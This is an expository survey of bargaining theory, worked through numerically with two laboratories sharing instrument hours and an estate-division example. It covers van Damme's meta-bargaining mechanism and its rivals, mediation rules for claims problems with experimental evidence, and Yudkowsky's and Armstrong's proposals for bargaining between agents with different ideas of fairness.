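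No other solution passes, because any solution that departs from Nash's in some problem gives one party less there than Nash's would. That party then has a reason to propose the Nash solution instead, though switching helps only if the other side then concedes, as A did in the example. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) describes van Damme's convergence result as holding under conditions related to risk aversion, which is why risk sensitivity is on the list of requirements.

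### The part played by irrelevant alternatives

B's proposal does not change because the Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the bargaining axiom that removing unchosen options should not change the agreement. (Arrow's condition of the same name is a different requirement, about rankings.) The first round of caps removes only outcomes in which A gets more than 72 or B gets more than 30, and both original proposals remain available. Even so, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives less to A, whose maximum has fallen from 120 to 72.

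The two solutions are otherwise similar. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* considers solutions that satisfy a weak form of Pareto-optimality, treat the parties symmetrically and do not depend on the units in which utility is measured. Among these, only the Nash solution satisfies independence, and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is monotonic, which roughly means that enlarging a party's opportunities in certain ways never hurts it. Van Damme's procedure repeatedly shrinks the set of opportunities, and shrinking the set does not change the Nash solution as long as the outcome it selects remains available.

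Independence covers the removal of any unchosen outcomes, but the procedure only removes those that exceed somebody's demand. Van Damme shows that a much weaker axiom, called recursivity, can therefore replace independence. This somewhat strengthens the case for the Nash solution, since someone could doubt that unchosen outcomes are always irrelevant and still accept recursivity.

A supporter of Kalai–Smorodinsky would still object that A has a claim to 72 because it could originally have hoped for 120. The cap of 72 comes from A's own moderate proposal, but the procedure then treats it as the most A could ever have got. A gets less because it asked for less than everything, and the next round reduces its share again for the same reason. I find this objection hard to answer from within the model.

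 It amounts to saying that the procedure assumes the very thing the two laboratories disagree about.

The theorem also concerns which solution is advantageous to propose, which may differ from the one a party believes is fair. *A Mechanism For Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Peris Ferrando, Subiza and Marco, 1995) starts instead from two people who each have their own notion of a just outcome and need a compromise between them. On that reading, the procedure combines the two notions, and van Damme's four requirements determine which notions it accepts. Sincere believers in Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash end up at (60, 30), just as strategic parties do. A's view therefore has no influence on the result, which is odd for a compromise.

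### Rival mechanisms

The table above shows a different fault in the cell where A proposes Nash and B proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky. Each laboratory is arguing for the solution that suits the other. Their demands of 60 and 24 are compatible, and the caps keep them at those levels, although 12 of the 120 hours go unused. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that the procedure can violate Pareto-optimality in this way, even though every admissible solution satisfies it. Naeve-Steinweg's modified mechanism supports the same conclusion about the Nash solution and has some further desirable properties.

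The Minimal Agreement Procedure in Anbarci and Yi's *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (1992) instead improves the no-deal point at every stage, and its limit is Pareto-optimal. If, as the name suggests, the new no-deal point gives each laboratory the smaller of the two payoffs proposed for it, then proposals of (72, 24) and (60, 30) guarantee A a payoff of 60 and B a payoff of 24. That leaves 12 hours in dispute. Both solutions split them equally, so the final payoffs are (66, 27).

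This version gives A's viewpoint some weight, but it changes what the laboratories should propose. Given the same two solutions to choose from, A now always does better by proposing Kalai–Smorodinsky, and B by proposing Nash. The compromise at (66, 27) results from each side proposing the solution that favours it, and the Nash solution no longer has its special position.

In *The Averaging Mechanism*, Naeve-Steinweg (1997) shows that each party's best choice under that mechanism, whatever the other does, is its own dictatorial solution, the one that gives it as much as possible. The parties ignore fairness when they choose, so all the fairness in the outcome comes from the mechanism. The outcome is the discrete Raiffa solution, which reaches an agreement by repeated averaging. For the laboratories, the average of (120, 0) and (0, 40) is (60, 20). From there, the most that A can get without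 making B worse off is (80, 20), and the most that B can get without making A worse off is (60, 30). Those two points average to (70, 25), which uses all the hours.

Marco-Gil and colleagues call their mechanism Unanimous-Concession. In their main example, the parties hold "dual egalitarian criteria", meaning that one wants equal gains over the no-deal point and the other wants equal losses from the best outcome each could hope for. In this case the mechanism produces the Nash solution, which neither party proposed.

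Reconciling the same two viewpoints in a different way can lead to a different solution. Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, requires that each party get at least the smaller of the payoffs it would have under equal gains and equal losses. Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only two-party solution that meets this requirement and does not depend on the units used to measure each party's payoff. If units don't matter, we can rescale the payoffs so that both parties have the same maximum gain. Equal gains and equal losses then pick the same point, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, and no other outcome gives both parties their guaranteed minimum.

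Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, addresses the worry that van Damme's result depends on which solutions the bargainers are allowed to propose. Trockel's game allows every bargaining solution, so a utilitarian and an egalitarian could both take part. It works for any number of parties and still supports the Nash solution. This is a substantial improvement, but the parties could still dispute the rules of the game.

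Peris and Jiménez-Gómez (2012) also apply the approach to debts in *Mediation in Bankruptcy Problems*, and describe a process that ends midway between two rules.

### Does choosing a mechanism restart the dispute?

In 1988, Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is optimal to propose. Chun's version had defects, including a failure of Pareto-optimality. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (Naeve-Steinweg 2002) repaired them while still favoring the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. An earlier working paper, *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg 1997), modifies Chun's mechanism differently, so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem.

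| Mechanism | Solution it leads to | Payoffs for the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme, Trockel | Nash | (60, 30) |
| Chun, as repaired by Naeve-Steinweg | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (72, 24) |
| Naeve-Steinweg's other variant of Chun | Egalitarian | (40, 40) |
| Averaging | Discrete Raiffa | (70, 25) |

If the laboratories can foresee these results, A will prefer Chun's mechanism and B will prefer the egalitarian variant. Their disagreement about solutions has become a disagreement about mechanisms, for the same reasons and with the same payoffs at stake. They could bargain over the mechanism, but they would need another mechanism to do so. This regress is a serious problem for anyone who reads van Damme's theorem as proof that the Nash solution is the fairest. The theorem shows which solution to propose under one set of rules, and different proposals do better under other rules.

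Nalebuff's work suggests that bargainers might still disagree even if they agreed on the Nash solution. Nalebuff once negotiated with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to share savings of $5 million. The larger company asked for 80 percent, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the larger company could easily give up 80 percent. Both arguments appeal to equality, the first to equal gains and the second to equal sacrifices.

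Van Damme's formal example is a serving of broccoli that one person wants whole and another wants only two-thirds of. It is the laboratories' problem in different units. Applying Nash's axioms to gains splits the serving in half, which corresponds to (60, 30) for the laboratories. Applying them to sacrifices gives the midpoint of the Pareto-optimal line, which corresponds to (80, 20). A could therefore accept all of Nash's axioms and still hold out for 20 more units than the first solution gives.

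The most promising answer to the regress is to choose the mechanism early, before anyone knows which problems will come up. A prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky to Nash here only because B has a limited workload. Two laboratories that expect to share many instruments over many years, and cannot tell whose workload will be limited, have much less reason to fight over the mechanism. Choosing early removes a conflict of interest, but it does not resolve a sincere disagreement about whether unchosen options matter.

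An outsider could also make the choice. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) considers a framer writing a constitution, or an arbitrator setting the terms of a negotiation, without knowing what the parties want. One party makes a proposal, and a single round of counterproposals follows. The mechanism is designed to reach a compromise, defined as the policy whose lower score is highest when each policy is scored for both sides on a common scale. But that definition is a fairness criterion, which the framer has adopted before the parties arrive. The framer's authority ends the regress, much as an assumption ends it in a single-criterion model.

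*Compromising on Compromise Rules* leaves more to the parties. In its mechanisms, one side draws up a shortlist and the other picks from it, as is already done when appointing some supreme court justices. The parties help determine who draws up the list and how long it is. They still have to accept the procedure for settling those terms, but this may be easier than accepting a whole mechanism that someone else has fixed.

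The choice might also depend partly on facts. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) studies societies in which people can impose outcomes that break a social norm, at a cost to themselves, and asks which norms are easiest to sustain. Depending on what the technology allows, the answer may be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money. Two parties could investigate which assumptions fit their circumstances, which they couldn't do if they disagreed only about principles. But a norm can be easy to sustain and still be unfair, so the evidence would be relevant to fairness only for people who already think that fairness depends partly on stability.

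Vartiainen (2006), in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, studies what mechanisms in general can achieve, which avoids favouring any one of them. The parties divide a cake, and the mechanism must produce the right outcomes in equilibrium whatever their preferences are. Vartiainen argues that the smallest symmetric and Pareto-optimal solution such a mechanism can deliver contains every Pareto-optimal outcome that gives each party at least half of its maximum. Van Damme's procedure can be more precise because it takes the set of payoffs as known.

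Half of the maximum is 60 for laboratory A and 20 for laboratory B, so Vartiainen's condition allows only outcomes from (60, 30) to (80, 20). The Nash, Raiffa and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes lie in this range, as does the outcome Nalebuff derives from equal sacrifices. The utilitarian outcome (120, 0) and the egalitarian outcome (40, 40), which the two directors consider fair, both fall outside it.

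## Dividing an estate when several division rules are legitimate

When a company fails or a person dies in debt, the creditors may accept that every debt is valid and still disagree about who should bear the loss. Economists call this a claims problem. It consists of an estate, E, and a list of claims that add up to more than E. A division rule determines how much each claimant gets in every such problem. It must distribute the whole estate and give each claimant between zero and the full amount of their claim.

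Many rules meet these requirements. *Mediation in claims problems* (Giménez-Gómez and Peris, 2014) models a mediator who uses two opposed rules instead of choosing one. The mediator uses them to guarantee each claimant a minimum and limit each to a maximum, and repeats this until the money runs out.

### Three rules and their mirror images

Suppose the estate is 200 and three people claim 100, 200 and 300. The claims add up to 600, so the shortfall is 400.

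| Rule | Award on a claim of c | Awards from an estate of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | c × E / (sum of claims) | (33.3, 66.7, 100) |
| Constrained equal awards | c or λ, whichever is smaller | (66.7, 66.7, 66.7) |
| Constrained equal losses | c − μ, or 0 if that is negative | (0, 50, 150) |

The numbers λ and μ are set so that the awards add up to the estate. Here λ is 66.7, which is less than every claim, so each person gets 66.7. If the shortfall were split equally, each person would lose 133.3, but the smallest claim is only 100. The person with that claim therefore loses all of it, and the other two lose 150 each, which is the value of μ.

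Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, consider all rules under which people with larger claims receive at least as much, and lose at least as much, as people with smaller ones. Among these rules, the smallest claimant does best under equal awards and the largest does best under equal losses.

Equal awards and equal losses are duals, meaning that one treats what is missing as the other treats what is available. If F is a rule and L is the shortfall, the dual rule gives claimant i

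cᵢ − Fᵢ(L, c).

To find the dual of equal awards, we apply equal awards to the shortfall of 400, which gives losses of (100, 150, 150). Subtracting these from the claims leaves (0, 50, 150), the equal-losses division. The proportional rule is self-dual, meaning it gives the same awards whether we divide the estate or the shortfall.

These claims come from the Babylonian Talmud, which awards (50, 75, 75) when the estate is 200, a division that none of the three rules produces. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, Aumann and Maschler (1985) explain the Talmud's answers by dividing the contested amount equally. The two smaller claimants get 125 between them. The one who claims 100 concedes 25 of this to the other, and they split the contested 100 equally, which gives 50 and 75. The same reasoning works for every other pair. The Talmud rule, which extends this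 principle to all claims problems, is also self-dual.

### The double recursive process

Giménez-Gómez and Peris begin with a set of legitimate principles, which the claimants accept or which law and tradition impose. The mediator then selects a reference rule that satisfies these principles. One way is to use the Lorenz comparison, which economists apply to incomes, to find the rule with the most even awards. If the only principles are the basic requirements for a division rule, that rule is equal awards.

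A rule is admissible if it satisfies the principles and awards every claimant an amount between what the reference rule and its dual would award. In the paper's terms, a claimant's "rights" are the least that any admissible rule would award them, and their "utopia" is the most.

In each round, the mediator

1. pays every claimant their floor,
2. cuts every claim down to its ceiling and subtracts the payment just made,
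3. applies both rules afresh to the remaining estate and the new claims.

With equal awards as the reference rule, the estate of 200 takes three rounds.

| Round | Estate | Claims | Equal awards | Equal losses | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | (100, 200, 300) | (66.7, 66.7, 66.7) | (0, 50, 150) | (0, 50, 66.7) |
| 2 | 83.3 | (66.7, 16.7, 83.3) | (33.3, 16.7, 33.3) | (33.3, 0, 50) | (33.3, 0, 33.3) |
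| 3 | 16.7 | (0, 16.7, 16.7) | (0, 8.3, 8.3) | (0, 8.3, 8.3) | (0, 8.3, 8.3) |

The payments add up to (33.3, 58.3, 108.3). This is exactly halfway between (66.7, 66.7, 66.7) and (0, 50, 150).

A claimant's floor and ceiling in the first round are the smaller and larger of the two rules' awards. Each rule hands out the whole estate, E, so the floors and ceilings together add up to 2E. After the mediator pays the floors, each claimant's new claim is the gap between their floor and ceiling, and these gaps add up to twice the money that remains. From the second round on, the shortfall therefore equals the remaining estate.

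When the shortfall equals the estate, the definition of duality implies that the two rules' awards to any claimant add up to that person's claim. Cutting the claim to its ceiling therefore removes as much as the claimant receives from the floor. In the second round, for example, the largest claimant has a claim of 83.3, receives 33.3 and gives up 33.3. Because everyone gets one unit for each unit they give up, each person has received half of their original gap by the time the claims have shrunk to nothing, and adding that half to the original floor gives the midpoint.

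This argument works only if the claims shrink to zero. They always do with equal awards and equal losses, because the largest claimant receives at least an equal share of the remaining estate in every round. The published theorem covers any reference rule, but the process stalls under some rules. Suppose two people each claim 100 from an estate of 100, and the reference rule pays the first person in full before the second gets anything. Its dual pays the second person first. Both floors are then 0 and both ceilings are 100, so the mediator pays nobody, cuts no claims, and faces the same problem in the next round. Few people would call such a rule fair between equal claimants, but the basic requirements do not exclude it.

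### When claimants choose the rules

Other models have no mediator, and each claimant proposes a rule. If the proposals differ, a fixed procedure adjusts the problem and applies the proposed rules again, much as van Damme's procedure does in bargaining. Herrero and colleagues describe three such procedures.

Youngsub Chun's diminishing claims procedure (1989) leaves the estate unchanged and repeatedly cuts each claim to the highest award that any proposed rule gives that person. In the example, if the proposals are equal awards and equal losses, the largest claimant's claim falls from 300 to 150, then to 122.2 and 103.7, and eventually to 66.7. The procedure ends at the equal-awards division whenever at least one person proposes equal awards, so the smallest claimant can always force that result.

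Carmen Herrero's unanimous concessions procedure (2003) pays each person the lowest award that any proposed rule gives them, and the unpaid part of their claim carries over to the next round. After the first payments of (0, 50, 66.7), the largest claimant still has by far the largest claim, so the equal-losses rule assigns that person all of the remaining estate, and the payments converge on (0, 50, 150). One proposal of equal losses is enough to produce this result. A third procedure, by Juan Moreno-Ternero, divides half of the remaining estate proportionally each time the proposals differ. Under this procedure, a single proposal of the proportional rule guarantees the proportional division.

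Each procedure thus selects a different rule, which brings back the regress problem in van Damme's model. The double recursive process uses Chun's cuts as its ceilings and Herrero's concessions as its floors. Applying only the ceilings leads to equal awards, applying only the floors leads to equal losses, and applying both in every round leads to the midpoint between them. Self-interested claimants would reach the same point in a game with both adjustments, since the one with the smallest claim would propose equal awards and the one with the largest would propose equal losses.

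Herrero and colleagues tested the three procedures on 300 students in Alicante. The students worked in groups of three to divide 20 units among claims of 49, 46 and 5, choosing from the three rules in the table above. Between 96 and 98 percent of the groups reached the division that their procedure favours. The students evidently understood their incentives, so we can infer very little from the results about what they considered fair.

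### Which rules people accept

The same students also played a game that did not favour any rule. Players received the award under their chosen rule only if more players in the group had chosen it than any other rule, and otherwise paid a small fine. When groups agreed, it was almost always on the proportional rule. When the instructions described a failed bank, they agreed on it in 55 percent of the first ten rounds and 89 percent of the last ten. When the instructions gave only the payoffs, the figures were 28 and 66 percent.

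The proportional rule was the best rule for the middle claimant and the second best for the other two, so the players may have chosen it as a convenient compromise rather than because they thought it was fairest. But the payoffs were the same with and without the story about the bank, so convenience can't explain why the story helped.

Herrero and colleagues then asked 164 other students, who had nothing at stake, to choose a rule for the same numbers in six situations.

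| Situation | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors in a failed bank | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Shareholders in a failed bank | 6% | 68% | 26% |
| Charities the bank had promised to support | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| Creditors of someone who has died | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Sons whose father promised them too much | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Taxpayers with different incomes | 11% | 56% | 33% |

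The proportional rule was the most popular choice in all six situations, but only 16 percent of the students chose it every time. Equal awards appealed to many students when the claimants were brothers. Equal losses did well when the claimants were charities, where the larger claims belonged to those with greater social importance, and when they were taxpayers, where the rule makes people with high incomes pay more. A mediator who used one pair of rules for all six situations would miss these differences.

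Hypothetical questions may not reveal what people would do with real money. Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness in bankruptcy situations*, had 109 Norwegian students earn claims by working in the laboratory for small firms, some of which then went bankrupt. Students with no stake in a particular bankruptcy decided how to divide what was left. The researchers estimate that 85 percent of the students followed the proportional rule, 12 percent equal losses and 3 percent equal awards, and they found no evidence that anyone followed the Talmud rule. About 15 percent of the decisions did not fit any of these rules, because they gave someone more than their claim or gave the smaller claimant the larger award.

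People who bargain on their own behalf behave differently. *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2006) reports an experiment in Vienna in which two people held claims of either 1,640 and 850 points or 1,980 and 510, with the larger claim going to the one who did better in a quiz. If the budget then shrank from 2,490 points to 2,050, each pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division and got nothing if they failed. A separate group of students judged what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair.

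| Claims | Proportional share of the higher claimant | Average impartial judgment | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,640 and 850 | 65.9% | 65.2% | 57.3% |
| 1,980 and 510 | 79.5% | 75.4% | 58.5% |

When the claims were very unequal, the average judgment was closer to equal awards, which would give the higher claimant 75.1 percent. Still, more individual answers were closest to the proportional rule than to any other. The proportional rule also came first when Gächter and Riedl described the rules to a third group and asked for a ranking.

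The actual agreements were much closer to an equal split. With claims of 1,980 and 510, the average agreement gave the lower claimant about 850 points. No division rule may give people more than they claimed, so many of the bargainers had abandoned a basic assumption of the theory. Gächter and Riedl suggest that the equal split attracted them because both sides would get nothing without a deal. The claims still had some influence, since every agreement in a control group without claims was an equal split.

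Given these results, it matters where a mediator gets the legitimate principles. Principles drawn from impartial judgments, at least those of students, would support a nearly proportional division, but principles inferred from what parties accept under pressure might even allow a party to receive more than it claimed.

### How neutral is the midpoint?

Giménez-Gómez and Peris say that the midpoint "neither favours nor hurts any particular agent". The midpoint is neutral between awards and losses because it is self-dual, meaning that dividing the shortfall instead of the estate gives the same result. The proportional rule and the Talmud rule are also self-dual, but they give the middle claimant 66.7 and 75, while the midpoint gives 58.3. Self-duality therefore can't be what makes the midpoint the right compromise.

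The paper adds a condition that does single out the midpoint. A claimant's amount above the floor must be the same whether the mediator divides the estate or the shortfall. Together with self-duality, this condition implies the midpoint in two lines of algebra. Someone who doubts that the midpoint is fair has just as much reason to doubt the condition.

A more serious problem is that the admissible zone excludes rules that satisfy all the principles. In the example, the two reference rules give the middle claimant 66.7 and 50, so the zone excludes the Talmud's award of 75. Yet the Talmud's division hands out the whole estate, keeps every award below the claim, and respects the order of the claims. Those requirements would allow the middle claimant anything from 33.3 to 100. The narrower range results mostly from the mediator's choice of two rules, but the process treats it as the full range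 the claimants could reasonably expect.

Changing the principles can change the reference rule and therefore the midpoint. *An axiomatic justification of mediation in bankruptcy problems* (Giménez-Gómez, 2011) considers three sets of principles, which lead to three different pairs of rules. The first pair is equal awards and equal losses. The second is Piniles' rule and its dual. Piniles' rule applies equal awards to half of each claim and then, if money remains, to the other halves. The third pair is the constrained egalitarian rule and its dual. The constrained egalitarian rule also begins with equal awards on half-claims, but it uses any further money to raise the lowest awards first. The 2014 paper adds a set of principles that only the proportional rule satisfies, so the mediator has nothing to average.

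| Reference rule | Its awards | Its dual's awards | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | (66.7, 66.7, 66.7) | (0, 50, 150) | (33.3, 58.3, 108.3) |
| Piniles | (50, 75, 75) | (16.7, 66.7, 116.7) | (33.3, 70.8, 95.8) |
| Constrained egalitarian | (50, 75, 75) | (0, 50, 150) | (25, 62.5, 112.5) |
| Proportional | (33.3, 66.7, 100) | (33.3, 66.7, 100) | (33.3, 66.7, 100) |

The largest claimant would get 112.5 under one set of principles and 95.8 under another, so claimants who know this table will want to argue about the principles. Taking the midpoint is best understood as applying a further fairness criterion, that two opposed viewpoints deserve equal weight. This is reasonable, but the claimants have to accept it in addition to their original principles.

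The midpoint may even violate one of those principles. Equal awards and equal losses both satisfy composition up, which requires that paying an estate in instalments give the same totals as paying it all at once, but their average does not. If two people claim 80 and 120 from an estate of 120, the midpoint is (50, 70). If the mediator pays out 100 first and the other 20 later, the midpoints are (40, 60) and (5, 15), which add up to (45, 75). A society could therefore adopt composition up as a legitimate principle and still get a mediated division that depends on whether the estate is paid in instalments.

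The process makes most sense when some claimants favour equal awards and others favour equal losses. In the Norwegian experiment, only about 15 percent of the arbitrators held either view, so the midpoint would give all the weight to two minorities. A dispute between the proportional rule and one of the other two is more likely, but those pairs are not duals. Giménez-Gómez and Peris prove that the process still ends at the midpoint if there are only two claimants, but with three it can end elsewhere. For an estate of 100 and claims of 50, 70 and 80, using equal awards and the proportional rule, the process ends at (28.8, 34.6, 36.7), while the average of the two rules is (29.2, 34.2, 36.7).

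## Yudkowsky's proposal: accept unfair bargains only if the other side loses too

Creditors can leave a disagreement about fairness to a mediator, but two parties who bargain without one must decide for themselves how to respond to a deal they consider unfair. If each rejects anything below what it considers its fair share, they will never reach a deal, even if their ideas of fairness differ by only a cent. A party that gives way to anyone who seems sincere is exploitable, because others can profit by claiming to hold a more demanding view of fairness.

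In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a policy meant to avoid both problems. The agents in the post are programs that can read each other's source code, so each can check what the other will do.

### Four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky's version, which lasts four rounds, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both defect in every round, they end with (8, 8), the no-deal point. If both cooperate in every round, they end with (12, 12), which Yudkowsky assumes is fair.

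Suppose the second player will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, but only if the first player cooperates in all four. The payoffs are then (9, 14). Accepting would give the first player 9 instead of 8, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse. Otherwise, any program that could read its code would offer it this deal and never (12, 12).

Suppose the second player honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair and that (12, 12) asks too much of it. (The game allows the second player only about 12.7 when the first gets 11, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.) If the first player accepted (11, 13), it would reward the second player for its belief. It can accept (10, 11) without doing so, because the second player gets less than it would have by agreeing to (12, 12). The second player can likewise accept (10, 11), because the first player gets less than the 11 that the second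 considers fair, and both players still get more than 8.

Yudkowsky proposes that an agent should accept less than it thinks is its fair share only if the other side also gets less than the agent thinks it should. He adds a similar condition for when bargaining fails. An agent should fall below its no-deal payoff only if its opponent does too, which rules out giving in to blackmail.

### A list of acceptable outcomes

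An agent can apply the principle by preparing a list of outcomes that get steadily worse for both sides. Yudkowsky's example begins with the fair outcome, (100, 100), and continues with (98, 99) and (96, 98). The list stops well short of the no-deal point if the terms become too skewed. The other agent prepares its own list, and unless one of them has an extreme idea of fairness, they should be able to agree on an outcome somewhere in between.

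The two laboratories can use the same method if we replace the lists with continuous rules. Suppose A considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome (72, 24) fair and B considers the Nash outcome (60, 30) fair. Each will accept less than it would get in the outcome it considers fair if, for every unit it gives up, the other laboratory gets at least k units less than in that same outcome. The table shows the best outcome that both rules allow.

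| Penalty k | Payoffs for A and B | Hours left unused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (60, 24) | 12 |
| 0.1 | (59.3, 22.7) | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | (52, 14) | 40 |

A larger penalty wastes more hours, but it also makes a player lose more by exaggerating. With k at 0.1, B's payoff would fall from 22.7 to 20.6 if B claimed that the egalitarian outcome (40, 40) was fair. The same claim would cut A's payoff from 59.3 to 38.1, a loss about ten times as large as B's.

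B could get 24 by adopting A's view of what is fair. Agreeing is always the better choice against an opponent whose rule is fixed, so any Pareto-optimal outcome is an equilibrium once both sides call it fair. The penalties give the laboratories a reason to agree but don't determine what they should agree on. Yudkowsky argues against simply giving way because an agent with a looser idea of fairness will do worse against opponents who are looking for someone to exploit.

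The penalty also has to leave the other side worse off after accounting for its alternatives. Yudkowsky considers a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half as many paperclips. This doesn't penalize a buyer who can get the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

### Refusing at random

Sometimes the players can't settle for a smaller deal. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer offers a split of 10 units, and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder can still penalize the proposer by refusing some of the time.

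A comment under Yudkowsky's post applies this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first player accepts (11, 13) with 80 percent probability, and otherwise both get 8. The second player then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal, and the first expects 10.4. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, notes that this leaves the second player indifferent between the two demands. The probability must therefore be slightly lower.

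Under Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game, a responder who thinks 5 of the 10 units is fair accepts any offer of 5 or more, and accepts a lower offer, s, with a probability just under 5/(10 − s). For an offer of 4, the probability must be below 5/6, or 83.3 percent. *Ultimatum Game*, a page on the reference site Arbital, uses 83 percent. The proposer then expects 0.83 × 6 = 4.98, less than the 5 it would get from a fair offer, and the responder expects 0.83 × 4 = 3.32. On average, refusals destroy 1.7 of the 10 units.

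Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* quotes a 2024 version in which the probability of accepting is 5/6 − ε for an offer of 4, 5/7 − 2ε for an offer of 3, and so on. The table uses ε = 1/300, which gives 83 percent for an offer of 4. The last column shows how often people accepted each offer in an experiment that *Ultimatum Game* cites.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Acceptance by people |
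|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 96% |
| 4 | 83.0% | 4.98 | 3.32 | 79% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 4.95 | 2.12 | 45% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 4.92 | 1.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 4.88 | 0.54 | 20% |

Yudkowsky says the aim is to limit losses when people honestly disagree about fairness, not to punish greed. The people in the experiment were much harsher. A proposer who offered them 2 could expect only about 2.2.

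Their harshness may be useful. Suppose you accept offers of 3 with a probability of 70 percent, so the proposer expects 4.90 from you. Some other responders, whom *Ultimatum Game* calls doves, accept such offers 90 percent of the time, so the proposer expects 6.30 from them. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering everyone 3 earns the proposer more than offering everyone 5. A low refusal rate therefore protects a responder only when enough other people also refuse.

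Causal decision theory, which judges a choice by what it causes, recommends accepting even one unit when the alternative is nothing, since refusing cannot change an offer already made. Yudkowsky relies instead on logical decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that others may have predicted how it decides. A proposer who foresees that you will accept one unit will offer you one. However, Yudkowsky concedes in the Astral Codex Ten essay that nobody has derived the rule from first principles.

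One obstacle is that the proposer can reason the same way and commit to a low offer, whatever the responder's policy is. Samin answers that the responder should react to the offer and ignore the commitment. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose that, for each driver, a fair agreement is worth 2, winning is worth 5 and a crash is worth -100. If the other driver has committed to going straight, you swerve 97 percent of the time, so that driver gets 1.85 on average, less than the 2 from a fair agreement. A critic in the comments replies that the other driver could just as well ignore your policy, hoping that you will give in. The positions are symmetric, and neither side has an obvious claim to commit first.

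Repeated offers cause a more practical problem. If you treat every offer separately, a proposer can start very low and improve the offer a little after each refusal. One commenter suggests that, after one refusal, you should consider only fair offers. Another points out that the proposer can then demand 9 of the 10 units, succeed about half the time, and otherwise fall back on an even split, averaging 7 units to your 3. Samin recommends explaining the policy first and applying random refusal only to a final offer. That helps if you can recognise a final offer, but a proposer may also have an honest reason to return with a better offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

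### Armstrong's alternative

The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests a simpler rule in a reply to Yudkowsky's post. Each side names the outcome it considers fair and receives the share that the other side named for it. If the first player names (12, 12) and the second names (11, 13), they get (11, 12). For the laboratories the result is (60, 24), the first row of the penalty table. The rule assumes that each side's view favours itself, because otherwise the shares might add up to more than is available.

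Any outcome better for either side would give one of them more than the other considers fair, so this outcome wastes less than Yudkowsky's lists. Exaggerating your claim also gains you nothing, because it affects only the other side's payoff.

The main objection to the rule is that B gets 24 whatever it claims, so it loses nothing by naming (40, 40) and reducing A's payoff from 60 to 40. A commenter imagines "pirates", agents who choose whatever is worst for others when their own payoff is the same either way. Even a tiny penalty would give a pirate a reason not to do this, but Armstrong's rule has none. Armstrong also accepts that a party could blackmail the other by threatening to change its claim unless it gets something.

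Defenders of the rule reply that threats can arise under any system. Even if a coin toss decided which party would dictate the outcome, each could promise to be a kinder dictator in exchange for the same promise. Another reply is that an agent known never to give in to blackmail doesn't need a penalty. But such a reputation doesn't deter the pirate, who wants nothing in return, so keeping at least a small penalty seems sensible.

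The minimum penalty depends on whom the agents expect to meet. The commenter who described the pirates thinks the penalty could shrink towards zero between agents that fully understand and trust each other's code, so that Yudkowsky's result would approach Armstrong's. Another commenter reaches the same limit by letting both agents choose their acceptance rules optimally. But in a population with many doves, skewed claims would still be profitable if the penalty were tiny.

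### A version with a proof

*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (Garrabrant, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a procedure for any finite number of players and proves that it always has a result. Each player has finitely many actions and may choose among them at random. An outcome r specifies every player's probabilities, and rᵢ is player i's part of it. Each player also has a continuous payoff function and a fair set Fᵢ, which contains the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited and may include some in which the player exploits others.

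The procedure finds the outcomes that belong to every fair set and picks one that is Pareto-optimal among them. Like Sen's intersection ranking, it relies on what all the viewpoints have in common, so it cannot pick an outcome if the fair sets don't overlap.

They do overlap if each player's fair set has a particular form. For every outcome r, the player must have a set fᵢ(r) of acceptable responses, and

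Fᵢ = {r : rᵢ is in fᵢ(r)}.

The set of acceptable responses can never be empty, and any mixture of two acceptable responses must be acceptable too. The function fᵢ must also have a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of outcomes and acceptable responses approaches a limit, the response in the limit must also be acceptable. Each player therefore has some way to act without feeling exploited, whatever the other players do.

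Under these assumptions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees an outcome in which every player's part is an acceptable response. The set of such outcomes is compact, so some of them are best for player 1. Among those, some are best for player 2, and so on. Any outcome that remains after the last player is Pareto-optimal among the outcomes that everyone accepts.

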